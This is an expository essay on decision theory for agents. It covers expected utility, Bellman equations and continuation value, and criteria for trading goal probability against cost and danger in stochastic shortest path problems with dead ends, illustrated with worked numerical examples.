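# Choosing an action by its chance of success, its cost, its danger and the options it leaves open

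## What must an agent weigh when it picks an action?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what their results will be. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. It needs only actions to choose from, beliefs about how likely each action's possible results are, and preferences among those results.

An agent must weigh an action's chance of success, its cost, its danger and the options it leaves open. For example, a motorist who is low on fuel might consider taking a mountain road. The road gives her some chance of reaching her goal, which is to arrive on time. Its cost is the fuel she burns in climbing. It is also dangerous because there may be ice. Danger is the chance of a serious loss, weighted by the size of the loss. It differs from ordinary cost in that she expects to burn the fuel every time but to meet ice only rarely. Finally,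 the road leaves her few options because it has no turnings for fifty miles, so if she hears on the radio that the pass is closed, there is little she can do.

Versatility, the last consideration, is the least familiar and requires some definitions. A *position* is the situation an agent is in after an action, including the resources it has left and what it can do next; planning researchers call it a state. An *option* is a later course of action that a position leaves open, not the financial contract. A *versatile position* is one from which the agent can take many different later courses at low cost; economists call it "flexible". In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) called preserving flexibility a neglected aspect of behaviour under risk, although it matters a good deal when people hold liquid assets or put off an irreversible investment.

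### Putting unlike things on one scale

An agent that only maximises its *goal probability*, the chance that it reaches its goal, would make any sacrifice for the smallest gain in that chance. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth point out that an agent whose only goal is to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk on the pavement or visit the ground floor of a building. Goal probability also treats all failures alike, even though arriving an hour late is very different from going over the edge.

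The standard remedy is to give every outcome a number, its *utility*, which is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ p(o | a) u(o), where the sum is over the possible outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Maximising the probability of reaching the goal is the special case in which every success has utility 1 and every failure has utility 0.

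In an invented example, a good outcome is worth 100, a mediocre one 60 and a disaster −1,000. A bold action brings the good outcome 95% of the time and the disaster 5% of the time, so its expected utility is 95 − 50 = 45. A cautious action brings the good outcome 30% of the time, the mediocre one 69% and the disaster 1%, so its expected utility is 30 + 41.4 − 10 = 61.4. The cautious action has the higher expected utility, though it brings the good outcome less than a third as often. If the disaster were worth −200 instead, the bold action would score higher, by 85 to 69.4. The ranking can therefore depend on how bad the worst case is, which is often the number the agent knows least about.

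*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) describes an early attempt to build a planner on this basis. It uses a stock puzzle of the time, in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. The usual planning programs searched for a sequence of steps that would get the monkey fed, but could not weigh a plan's cost against its reliability. Feldman and Sproull gave the meal a value of 200 points and each step a cost: 13 for walking to the best box, 36 for pushing it, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating. The box is wooden with probability 0.8; otherwise it is cardboard and collapses. A successful attempt therefore nets 126 points and a failed one loses 69, so the plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87.

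The monkey can also find out about the box before relying on it. A free and perfect test of every box would raise the plan's value from 87 to 121. Realistic tests do much worse. Thumping the box, at a cost of 10 and with no errors, raises the value only to 88. Inspecting it from across the room, at a cost of 20 and with a one-in-ten error rate, lowers the value to 69. Tests are weighed in the same sum as walking and climbing, and sometimes a test is not worth its cost.

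Another improvement to the plan shows the value of versatility more clearly. If the box collapses, the monkey can clear away the wreckage and try a second box. That fallback is worth 45 points, while giving up is worth 0, and including it raises the plan's expected utility from 87 to 96. The whole gain comes from what the monkey can still do after the first box fails, since that box is no sturdier or easier to reach than before.

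### Continuation value and the Bellman equation

To weigh an action's consequences properly, an agent needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in each position, rather than a fixed list of steps. It also needs a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead over which it adds up its returns. The *continuation value* of a position is what the agent can expect to gain from there if it acts well.

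The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to find the best policy without computing what every possible policy would bring in. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) pointed out that there are far too many policies to list, even for problems of moderate size. Under the best policy, whatever the agent's first decision was, its remaining decisions must be the best ones for the position it is now in. Bellman called this the principle of optimality. It means that the agent can choose its present action without settling all the later ones, as long as it knows what each next position is worth.

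In the notation of a current set of lecture notes, Van Roy (2025), in *Value Functions*, writes the value of an action with T steps to go essentially as follows:

Q_T(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{T−1}(s′)

V_T(s) = the largest Q_T(s, a) over all actions a, with V_0(s) = 0

In the *Bellman equation*, the value of taking action a in position s is its immediate return r plus the continuation value V of each position s′ that might come next, weighted by the probability P of landing there. The values are calculated backwards from the last step. With no steps left, every position is worth nothing. With one step left, a position is worth the best immediate return available in it, and those values are used to calculate the values with two steps left, and so on. For a process with no fixed end, one usually multiplies the continuation value by a discount factor slightly below 1 so that the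 total stays finite. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explains that an agent takes the largest immediate reward at its last step but may accept less at earlier steps.

One of Bellman's examples shows an agent doing this. A miner has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine either brings up a fixed fraction of the gold left in that mine or wrecks the machine for good. A wrecked machine is a *dead end*, a position from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. In Bellman's solution, the miner divides the gold he can expect right now from each mine by what he stands to lose through the risk of wrecking the machine, and chooses the mine with the higher ratio.

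Suppose, with figures that are not Bellman's, that the Anaconda mine holds 100 units of gold and the Bonanza mine holds 60. Each day the machine brings up half of the gold in the mine where it works, if it survives. It survives a day in Anaconda with probability 0.8 and a day in Bonanza with probability 0.95. Anaconda offers more expected gold today, 40 units against 28.5, but the machine is four times as likely to break there. Over two days, working Anaconda first and then Bonanza yields 62.8 units on average, and the reverse order yields 66.5. The miner should start with the poorer mine because he is more likely to still have a working machine afterwards. Bellman warned that such a simple rule does not hold generally, and cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro from more complicated problems, where the equation still holds.

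Costs can enter this scheme in two places. In the monkey's plan, they are deducted from the immediate return. In another of Bellman's examples, an investor divides his capital between two uses at every stage, and each use consumes part of what he puts in. He begins the next stage with less capital, so the loss shows up as a lower continuation value rather than as a deduction. Either treatment is fine, but an agent that deducts the price of its fuel and also lowers the value of its next position because the tank is emptier may be counting the same cost twice.

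### Why exact calculation needs no bonus for versatility

Versatility could also be counted twice. Van Roy describes a cleaning robot in a hallway of five cells, each with a one-in-ten chance of a new spill at every step. The robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and it cleans a spill by staying with it for one step. It incurs a penalty at each step for every spill still on the floor. Under the best policy, the robot moves to the middle cell when the floor is clean and goes straight to the spill when there is only one, at the left-hand end.

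The robot prefers the middle of the hallway even though Van Roy gave it no reward for being there. The preference follows from the Bellman equation, because the robot may take longer to reach the next spill from either end, which gives the end cells lower continuation values. The value V therefore already includes the middle cell's versatility. When there is a spill to clean at one end, cleaning it is worth more than staying in the middle, so the robot goes.

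An agent that could compute everything would therefore need no separate term for versatility, and adding one would do harm. If a designer gave the robot a bonus for standing in the middle of the hallway, on top of the exact continuation value, a large enough bonus would keep it there while the ends stayed dirty.

Computing everything is a demanding condition, though, because the agent needs correct probabilities and utilities and a complete list of its later actions. If its model leaves out some future uses of a versatile position, the agent can undervalue that position even when its calculation is exact for the model.

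The other obstacle is the size of the calculation. *Decision Processes* has an example with only 100 positions and 4 actions, which allows 4^100 policies, or about 10^60. With the Bellman equation, the agent doesn't have to list every policy, but it still has to find a value for every position, and the number of positions also grows quickly. Van Roy's hallway has 160 positions, since the robot can be in any of 5 cells and each cell can be clean or dirty. A floor of a hundred cells would have about 10^32.

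So real agents use simpler methods. The operations researcher Warren Powell distinguishes two broad strategies in *Lookahead Policies*: the agent can approximate the value of the next position, or it can plan explicitly some way into the future. Researchers have given the first strategy the most attention, but Powell's *Value function approximations (VFAs)* lists it among the methods least used in practice. Planning ahead can work well even with simple methods. Van Roy reports an experiment with a form of solitaire in which the player sees every card from the start. A prominent American mathematician who had studied the game for years won 36.6% of the time. A program tried each possible move by playing the game out to the end with a simple scoring rule, then used the improved player for the next round of trials. After five rounds, it won about 70% of its games.

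Feldman and Sproull met the same limit in planning. Working out more fallbacks for the monkey takes effort, and they proposed stopping when the effort outweighs the most it could add to the plan's value. Their plan was worth 96 points and had an upper bound of 104, so planning more fallbacks could add at most 8. That bound covered only the kind of improvement they considered when they calculated it, and when they included a test of the box, the best plan was worth 105. They also noted that programs for problems as large as chess use a rough estimate of a partial plan's value, because nobody can compute the value of the complete plan.

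A separate term for versatility is one of these rough estimates. It stands in for the part of continuation value that the agent did not compute, so its size should depend on how much the rest of the calculation left out.

### An expedition chooses a camp

The following example involves all four considerations. An expedition must now choose between two places to camp. Later it will be needed at one of three sites, where success is worth 100 points. The specialised camp is close to site 1 and gives a 0.9 chance of success there, but the expedition cannot reach the other two sites from it. The junction camp is where the paths meet, and from it the expedition has a 0.8 chance of success at whichever site it is needed.

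The junction camp also has an extra penalty of 5 points. Two points are for resources, since supplies have further to travel. The other three are for danger. The junction has a 1% chance of an accident that would leave the expedition 300 points below what it could otherwise expect, and 1% of 300 is 3.

| | Specialised camp | Junction camp |
|---|---|---|
| Sites within reach | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Chance of success at a site within reach | 0.9 | 0.8 |
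| Extra charge for resources | 0 | 2 |
| Extra charge for danger | 0 | 3 |
| Expected utility if site 1 is certain | 90 | 75 |

Suppose the expedition knows it will have to go to site 1. The specialised camp is then worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points and the junction camp 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, so the specialised camp is better by 15 points. The paths from the junction to sites 2 and 3 add nothing to the junction camp's continuation value, because the expedition will never have a reason to take them. They can add value only when the site is uncertain.

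## How should the chance of success be traded against cost?

The expedition could compare its camps because a success was worth 100 points and every cost was measured in the same points. Planners often don't know what a success is worth in units of cost. A drone operator may know how much battery each route uses and how often drones should arrive, but not how many units of battery an arrival is worth. Planning researchers have proposed several ways to choose a policy without this value, but most of them still include one.

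### When every policy might fail

The standard model is the *stochastic shortest path problem*. An agent moves between positions by taking actions with uncertain results, and each action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The model needs no reward for reaching a goal, because only reaching one stops the costs from adding up.

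The model requires at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) show in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that an agent with a known starting position can still minimise expected cost if it can avoid the dead ends. The calculation keeps raising the cost of each dead end until it excludes the routes that lead there. On some tasks, though, every policy might end in a dead end. Their example is climbing Mount Everest, where no amount of care rules out a fatal accident.

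Expected cost can't be used to rank policies that might lead to a dead end. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so a policy that reaches one with probability 0.001 has an infinite expected cost, and so does a policy that reaches one with probability 0.9.

A planner could instead stop counting costs when the agent enters a dead end. This keeps the average cost finite, but the agent can then lower its cost by failing quickly. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example in which one policy reaches the goal 95% of the time at an average cost of 1.1. Another policy incurs a cost of −1 at its first step and reaches the goal only 5% of the time, for an average cost of −0.9. An agent that minimises expected cost picks the second policy. The same problem can arise without negative costs, because an agent that walks off a cliff at its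 first step also incurs very little cost.

### Goal probability first, cost second

The simplest repair is to ignore cost and maximise goal probability, a criterion that planning researchers call MAXPROB. If G*(s) is the highest chance of reaching the goal from position s, then

G*(s) = the largest Σ P(s′ | s, a) · G*(s′) over all actions a, with G* = 1 at the goal

This is the Bellman equation with the costs taken out. It also locates the dead ends, which are the positions where G* is 0.

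If an agent maximises only its probability of reaching the goal, even a tiny gain in that probability outweighs any cost, as it did for the agent that would never get into a car. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport before 11 p.m. Her probability of arriving in time is 0.999 if she leaves now and 0.998 if she leaves in two hours. If she maximises goal probability, she leaves at once, giving up two hours at home to raise her chance of success by 0.001. She also has no reason to choose the policy with the lower cost when two policies are equally likely to succeed.

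Several researchers deal with the ties by letting cost decide them. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion, S3P, the agent first finds the policies with the highest goal probability. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest

E[C | the agent reaches the goal]

Here C is the total cost of a run (one execution of the policy from start to finish), and the average covers only the runs that reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues arrive at the same ordering by setting the penalty for a dead end to infinity, and call the result iSSPUDE. S3P also allows negative costs, but Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) point out in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* that the two criteria select the same policies when every action has a positive cost.

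*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) ranks policies first by goal probability, then by average cost over all runs, including the cost the agent incurs before it enters a dead end. This criterion is called MCMP, short for "min-cost given max-prob".

S3P and MCMP can lead to different choices. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time, the highest rate possible. Policy A costs 10 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. Policy B costs 12 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails. Under S3P the agent picks A, because it compares only the costs of success, and 10 is less than 12. Under MCMP it picks B, because A costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 on average and B costs 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11.

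Kolobov and colleagues also show how to calculate the average cost over successful runs only. The agent calculates G* for every position and discards every action that would lower it. It then multiplies the probability of each move from s to s′ by G*(s′)/G*(s), which gives the probability of that move among successful runs. The altered problem has no dead ends, so the agent can minimise expected cost in the ordinary way.

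However, none of these tie-breaking rules allows a real trade between the chance of success and cost. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that an agent that puts goal probability strictly first can accept an arbitrarily large rise in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person wants to cross a river that runs down to a waterfall. She can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge, or stop sooner and swim. Each attempt to swim one place across succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the current carries her one place towards the waterfall. Her chance of reaching the falls shrinks the further upstream she enters the water and is negligible from several thousand metres up, but a strict maximiser of goal probability still walks all the way to the bridge.

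### Putting a price on failure

An agent can trade the chance of success against cost if failure has a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that she has an expensive ticket for it. A business jet would almost certainly get her there. A scheduled flight with a connection is far cheaper but might make her miss the concert. If missing it costs her only the price of the ticket, she should take the scheduled flight.

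In their model, fSSPUDE, the agent pays a penalty D for failing. The expected cost J of a position is

J(s) = the smaller of D and the lowest [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)] over all actions a

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in position s. The agent can therefore give up anywhere by paying D. Kolobov and colleagues added this choice because charging D only in dead ends gives an odd result. Suppose D is 100, and a position has a single action that costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so it would rank below a dead end even though the agent might still succeed from it.

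The penalty D serves as the missing value of the goal. Minimising E[C] + D × (1 − G), where G is the goal probability, leads to the same choices as maximising D × G − E[C], which is ordinary expected utility with a goal worth D, like the monkey's meal of 200 points. An agent that knows what the goal is worth can therefore set D to that amount and needs no special criterion.

Planners often choose the penalty for failure, D, by guesswork. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between an action that costs 3 and always succeeds and an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between them. They prove that for any given problem, a large enough penalty yields the same policies as iSSPUDE, but they know of no principled way to choose it. On 21 benchmark problems, a guess of 500 gave policies that were also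 the best under the infinite penalty, and the calculation ran at least ten times faster. But Freire and Delgado prove that for every fixed D, there is some problem in which the agent prefers a policy with a lower probability of reaching the goal. This is a defect if the planner chose D simply to make the agent put success first, but not if D is what the goal is worth.

Discounting is another way to keep the total finite. The agent minimises E[Σ γᵗ · cₜ], where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1. If a dead end costs 1 per step for ever and γ is 0.95, its total discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Discounting therefore gives failure a finite cost that nobody explicitly chose.

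Discounting also makes long successful routes look almost as bad as failure. With γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step, a certain route of 60 steps has a discounted cost of about 19.1. A gamble that takes two steps and then succeeds one time in ten, with a dead end otherwise, has an expected discounted cost of 0.1 × 1.95 + 0.9 × 20 ≈ 18.2, so the agent takes the gamble. Moving γ closer to 1 fixes this case, but Freire and Delgado show that every fixed γ has problems where the agent prefers the policy that is less likely to succeed.

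### A utility that puts goals first

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion that allows a trade but limits it in advance, whatever the problem. They began with preferences over finished runs. Any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, regardless of cost, and a cheap success is better than an expensive one. Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run the utility

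U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

where u(C) is the utility of having spent C, and K is a constant bonus for success. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected U.

Three conditions guarantee the original preferences. The utility u must stay between a lowest value U_min and a highest value U_max, it must fall as cost rises, and K must be greater than U_max − U_min. For example, e^(−0.1C) is 1 at zero cost and approaches 0 as cost grows, so any K above 1 will do. Even a very expensive success then scores at least K, while a free failure scores only 1. The limits on u are essential because if utility kept falling by one point per unit of cost, an expensive enough success would score below a cheap failure, however large K was.

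An agent that ranks runs this way doesn't have to maximise goal probability, because it still averages over runs and can accept a few more failures in return for cheaper successes. Freire and Delgado work out how many more. Take a policy with goal probability G and a cheaper rival with a lower goal probability G′. The agent can prefer the rival only if

G′ / G > K / (U_max − U_min + K)

The proof compares the safer policy's worst case with its rival's best case. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the safer policy always incurs a very high cost, and its expected utility is K × G. In the best case, the rival's successes cost nothing, and its expected utility is (1 + K) × G′. If (1 + K) × G′ is no greater than K × G, the rival can't have the higher expected utility.

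Their example compares a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at an average cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at an average cost of 1. An agent that puts goal probability strictly first accepts the extra cost of 999 for one percentage point. A GUBS agent whose utility of cost has a range of 1 is certain to do the same if K is above 89, because K/(1 + K) is then more than 0.89/0.90. With a smaller K, the choice depends on u. Suppose that u is e^(−0.1C), every success costs exactly the average, and failed runs cost so much that their utility is close to 0. With K = 10, the lower-cost policy has the higher expected utility, about 9.7 compared with 9.0. With K = 100, the higher-cost policy is better, with 90.0 compared with 89.8.

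The limit holds for every problem, so it is more useful than a penalty that the planner must adjust each time. According to Crispino and colleagues, GUBS and a variant of MCMP are the only known criteria that trade probability against cost and can guarantee any chosen ratio between 0 and 1. In their example, a guaranteed ratio of 0.998 would let the traveller leave for the airport now or in two hours, but not stay at home all day. Under Freire and Delgado's formula, that ratio requires a K of 499 times the range of u.

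GUBS takes more computation because the best action can depend on the cost so far. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the first 10 units of cost reduce utility by 0.63 and the next 10 by only 0.23. As cost builds up, further cost reduces utility less while the bonus K stays the same, so the agent becomes more willing to accept extra cost for a better chance of success. To find the best policy, Freire and Delgado include the cost so far, C, in the position. An action with cost c then changes utility by u(C + c) − u(C), and these changes add up to the total change in utility. The agent can work backwards from the highest cost it allows for, as in the Bellman equation.

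The number of positions can become very large, or infinite if costs have no upper limit. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that the best policy has a finite description when u is exponential. The exact solution still takes a lot of memory, but they found that simpler policies could use less with only a small loss in performance.

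Freire and Delgado tested the criterion on a small version of the river, 5 places wide and 100 long. The agent starts beside the waterfall, and crossing by the bridge takes 201 steps and always succeeds. They set the chance that the current carries a swimmer downstream at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and tried 83 values of K, 72 penalties and 16 discount factors. With K = 1, the theory guarantees only that the agent will reach the goal at least half the time. It did so more than 96% of the time in all three currents, so the bound can be very loose.

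In the two weaker currents, GUBS, penalties and discounting gave similar trade-offs. In the strongest, the GUBS agent had a lower probability of reaching the goal for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility, but e^(−0.1C) is risk-seeking over costs. An agent with this utility would prefer an equal chance of a cost of 0 or 20 to a certain cost of 10. A more likely reason is that the agent was maximising a curved utility while the comparison used plain average cost. The gap narrowed when they made the curve flatter.

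### Counting only the runs that succeed

Roche and colleagues ask the operator for a minimum goal probability instead of a bonus or a penalty. The agent then solves

minimise E[C | the agent reaches the goal], subject to G ≥ p

where p is the operator's minimum. If p is the highest probability anyone can achieve, this is S3P, and a lower p gives the agent room to save. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, had already stated the problem with a cap on the chance of failure, and solved an approximation of it. Roche and colleagues, who do not cite that paper, give an exact method for cases where costs are whole numbers and the agent has a fixed budget.

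They argue for their criterion with a counterexample to penalties. A safe policy always reaches the goal and costs 20. A risky policy spends 5 on its first step and then enters a dead end 60% of the time. In the other 40% of runs it reaches the goal at a total cost of 25. It is worse on both counts. Yet with a penalty of 10, its expected cost is

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 10 + 9 = 19

so an agent that minimises expected cost chooses it over the safe policy. Its failures come early and cheaply, and they pull the average down. Requiring a minimum goal probability helps only if the minimum is above 0.4.

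With a penalty of D, the risky policy costs 13 + 0.6 × D, so the safe policy costs less once D exceeds about 11.7. A penalty of 10 implies that reaching the goal is worth 10, and no agent should incur a cost of 20 for that. Under Kolobov and colleagues' rule, the agent could avoid doing so by giving up at the start for 10. In Roche and colleagues' version, the agent can give up only in a dead end, so it has to set out, and its least costly way to stop is to head for a dead end. The example is therefore more an objection to a badly chosen penalty than to penalties in general. It is still a practical concern because planners do guess the penalty.

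Under the new criterion, as under GUBS, the best action depends on the cost already spent. This goes against the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. It also differs from the ordinary shortest path problem, where the cost already spent adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next. The new criterion averages cost over successful runs only, so if an agent has already spent c, raising its chance of success brings more runs with that c into the average.

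Roche and colleagues show this with a single position and two actions. The slow action costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The quick action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6; otherwise it leads to a dead end. Suppose the operator requires a goal probability of 0.64. An agent that tries the slow action once and then switches to the quick one meets the requirement exactly, and its successful runs cost 5.84 on average. An agent that ignores the cost so far has to choose between the actions with the same odds every time, so the lowest average it can achieve is about 6.13.

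The method starts with a guess at the average cost of a success. It finds the best policy for that guess, replaces the guess with the average that this policy actually achieves, and repeats until the average stops changing. In each round, it also adds a bonus for success and adjusts the bonus until the probability of reaching the goal meets the required minimum. The result is either one policy or two policies, one of which is chosen at random before the agent starts.

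In this calculation a successful run counts as its total cost minus a number Λ, which is the current guess plus the bonus, and a failed run counts as 0. Once a run has cost more than Λ, the agent scores better by failing than by succeeding. Suppose a commuter's journey costs 10 on half of all days and 50 on the other half. If she always completes it, her successes cost 30 on average. If she turns back on every bad day, she succeeds half the time and her successes cost 10. With p = 0.5, the criterion favours turning back, even if she finds out that it is a bad day only when the journey has already cost 45 and finishing would cost 5 more. So the conditional criterion can favour failure too, and only the operator's minimum limits this.

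This affects how to read the benchmark results. Roche and colleagues tested 16 problems, each with 20 evenly spaced values of p. Seven were versions of the river problem, and nine came from Triangle Tireworld, in which a car crosses a triangular grid, may get a flat tyre after each move, and finds spares mainly along a longer route around the edge. They measured how much each method lowered the cost of successful runs compared with S3P. The rival method minimised expected cost with a penalty, under the same minimum goal probability. They tried four penalties for it and kept the best result.

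| Problems | Average saving, penalty method | Average saving, conditional cost | Largest saving, conditional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld (9) | 0–7% | 10–23% | 28–60% |
| River (7) | 0–40% | 23–50% | 45–61% |

The new method lowered the average cost of a success more than its rivals did on every problem, and took less than 5 seconds on each. But Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods were not designed to lower this average. The reductions also grow as p, the minimum chance of success, falls, so the largest ones occur at values of p that few operators would accept. In one Tireworld problem, S3P always succeeds at a cost of 47.1. With p = 0.02, the new method lowers the average cost of a success to 28.4, but 98% of its runs fail.

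The stronger argument for the method is that it gives the operator more control. In the same problem, its probability of reaching the goal stayed close to whatever minimum the operator set. With a penalty of 50, the rival method reached the goal about 94% of the time even when the operator set a minimum of only 15%, and with a penalty of 100 it always reached the goal. The operator's minimum had no effect there because the penalty alone determined how often the rival method reached the goal.

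Roche and colleagues argue that the cost of failed runs should not count, whereas GUBS counts it because u(C) applies to every run. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, they say, those ten seconds have contributed nothing to putting out the fire, and the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how soon. They also object that K gives the operator no direct control over goal probability. They are right that K doesn't let the operator set the exact probability, but Freire and Delgado's bound does set a minimum, however loose.

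Whether to count the cost of failed runs depends on what the cost measures. If it is arrival time, a drone that never arrives has none, so leaving it out of the average makes sense. If it is money or fuel, the operator spends it whether or not the drone arrives, and a criterion that ignores spending on failed runs will favor wasteful policies. Trevizan and colleagues' MCMP includes the cost of failed runs for this reason. An operator who cares about both speed and fuel needs to track them separately.

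### When success per unit of cost misleads

People often avoid deciding how much success is worth by dividing the chance of success by the cost. Suppose action X succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs 10, while action Y succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 30. X has the higher ratio, with 0.05 successes per unit of cost against 0.03 for Y, but whether it is the better choice depends on what the agent can do with the 20 units it saves.

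| Situation | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a goal worth 100 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 − 30 = 60 | Y |
| Budget of 300, many separate goals | 30 attempts, 15 successes | 10 attempts, 9 successes | X |
| Repeat until success | 10 / 0.5 = 20 per success | 30 / 0.9 ≈ 33 per success | X |

With a single attempt, the agent should compare the extra cost of an action with the expected value it adds. Y costs 20 more than X and raises the chance of winning a prize of 100 by 0.4, which adds 40 in expected value, so Y is better. The ratio is misleading because the agent can't spend the 20 it saves by choosing X on another try. If the prize were worth 50, the two actions would tie, and below that X would be better.

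With a fixed budget and many similar goals, the money saved buys more attempts. The extra 20 units that Y costs would pay for two more uses of X, which bring one success on average, while spending them on Y adds only 0.4. The ratio is then the right guide, except for any money left over when the budget doesn't divide evenly. It also works when the agent can repeat a failed attempt at the same price and with the same chance of success, because an action that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average.

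The ratio must include the cost of failures. In Roche and colleagues' counterexample, the risky policy costs 13 per attempt before any penalty and succeeds 40% of the time. An operator who keeps sending drones until one arrives would spend on average 13/0.4 = 32.5 per arrival, against 20 for the safe policy, even if the lost drones were free.

A low-cost, unreliable action is a good choice only if the agent can usually try again after a failure. Suppose that half of all failures, under either action, rule out another attempt, and that the agent keeps trying after the others. With a goal worth 100, X now reaches it with probability 0.67 at an expected cost of 13.3, for a net value of 53. Y reaches it with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 31.6, for a net value of 63. If the agent could try again after every failure, X would have the higher net value, at 80 compared with 67 for Y.

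## How should danger enter the decision?

An agent can try again after a failure only if the failure leaves it able to act. Some failures do far more harm than wasting an attempt. They are usually rare, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give a large loss that probably won't happen. It can weight the loss by its probability, use a utility function that penalizes large losses more than proportionally, judge each action only by its worst outcomes, or rule out actions whose chance of disaster is too high.

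These treatments can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose action A costs 10 for certain, while action B costs 5 with probability 0.99 and 405 with probability 0.01.

| Treatment | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 9 | B |
| Exponential utility, parameter 0.01 | 10 | 48 | A |
| Average of the worst 5% | 10 | 85 | A |
| Chance of a cost above 100, limit 2% | 0% | 1% | B |
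| Chance of a cost above 100, limit 0.5% | 0% | 1% | A |

### Charging the average loss

The simplest treatment puts a price on danger and adds it to the ordinary cost:

E[C] = ordinary cost + p × L

where p is the probability of the serious loss and L is its size. For B this is 5 + 0.01 × 400 = 9, so B is better than A by 1. The expedition's charge of 3 points for a possible accident was a price of this kind, and so is a finite penalty for a dead end.

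The average cost is a good guide if the agent will face the same choice many times and can absorb every loss, because its actual cost per run then tends to approach that average. This can take thousands of runs. Over 1,000 runs, B costs 9,000 on average against 10,000 for A, but B still has about a one-in-five chance of costing more. Over 10,000 runs, that chance is below 1%.

Many important choices come only once. Koenig's *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997) describes a choice between two free lotteries. The first has a 50% chance of paying $10 million and otherwise pays nothing, while the second always pays $4.5 million. Many people choose the second, even though its average payout is $500,000 lower. They are *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a certain result to a gamble with the same average.

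### Making large losses count for more

An agent that maximizes expected utility is risk-averse if its utility falls faster and faster as cost rises. The usual choice is *exponential utility*, where an outcome with cost C has utility −e^(θC). A larger θ makes the agent more risk-averse. With θ = 0.01, each further 100 of cost makes the outcome about 2.7 times as bad.

To compare gambles in units of cost, the agent calculates the *certainty equivalent*, the certain cost that it would find exactly as bad as the gamble:

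CE = (1/θ) · ln E[e^(θC)]

For B, the average of e^(0.01C) is 0.99 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 57.4 ≈ 1.61. Its logarithm is 0.479, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 48. The agent therefore treats B as equivalent to a certain cost of about 48, so it chooses A, which costs 10.

A common shortcut is to add a penalty for variance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that for small θ the certainty equivalent is close to the average cost plus θ/2 times the variance. B has a variance of 1,584, so the shortcut gives 9 + 7.9 = 16.9, far below the exact value of 48. The shortcut is inaccurate here because a rare, very large loss contributes much more to the exponential than to the variance.

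Exponential utility is popular mainly because it keeps planning manageable. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find the best policy for an agent with constant risk aversion. Their approach leads to a version of the Bellman equation:

J(s) = the lowest c(s, a) + (1/θ) · ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · e^(θJ(s′)) over all actions a

where J(s) is the certainty equivalent of all the costs still to come. The equation leaves out the cost so far, because adding the same amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. As Koenig explains, only linear and exponential utilities have this property. Freire and Delgado's GUBS lacks it because of the bonus for success, so their agent had to keep track of its spending. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that other curved utilities also reduce to an ordinary planning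 problem if the planner enlarges the set of positions.

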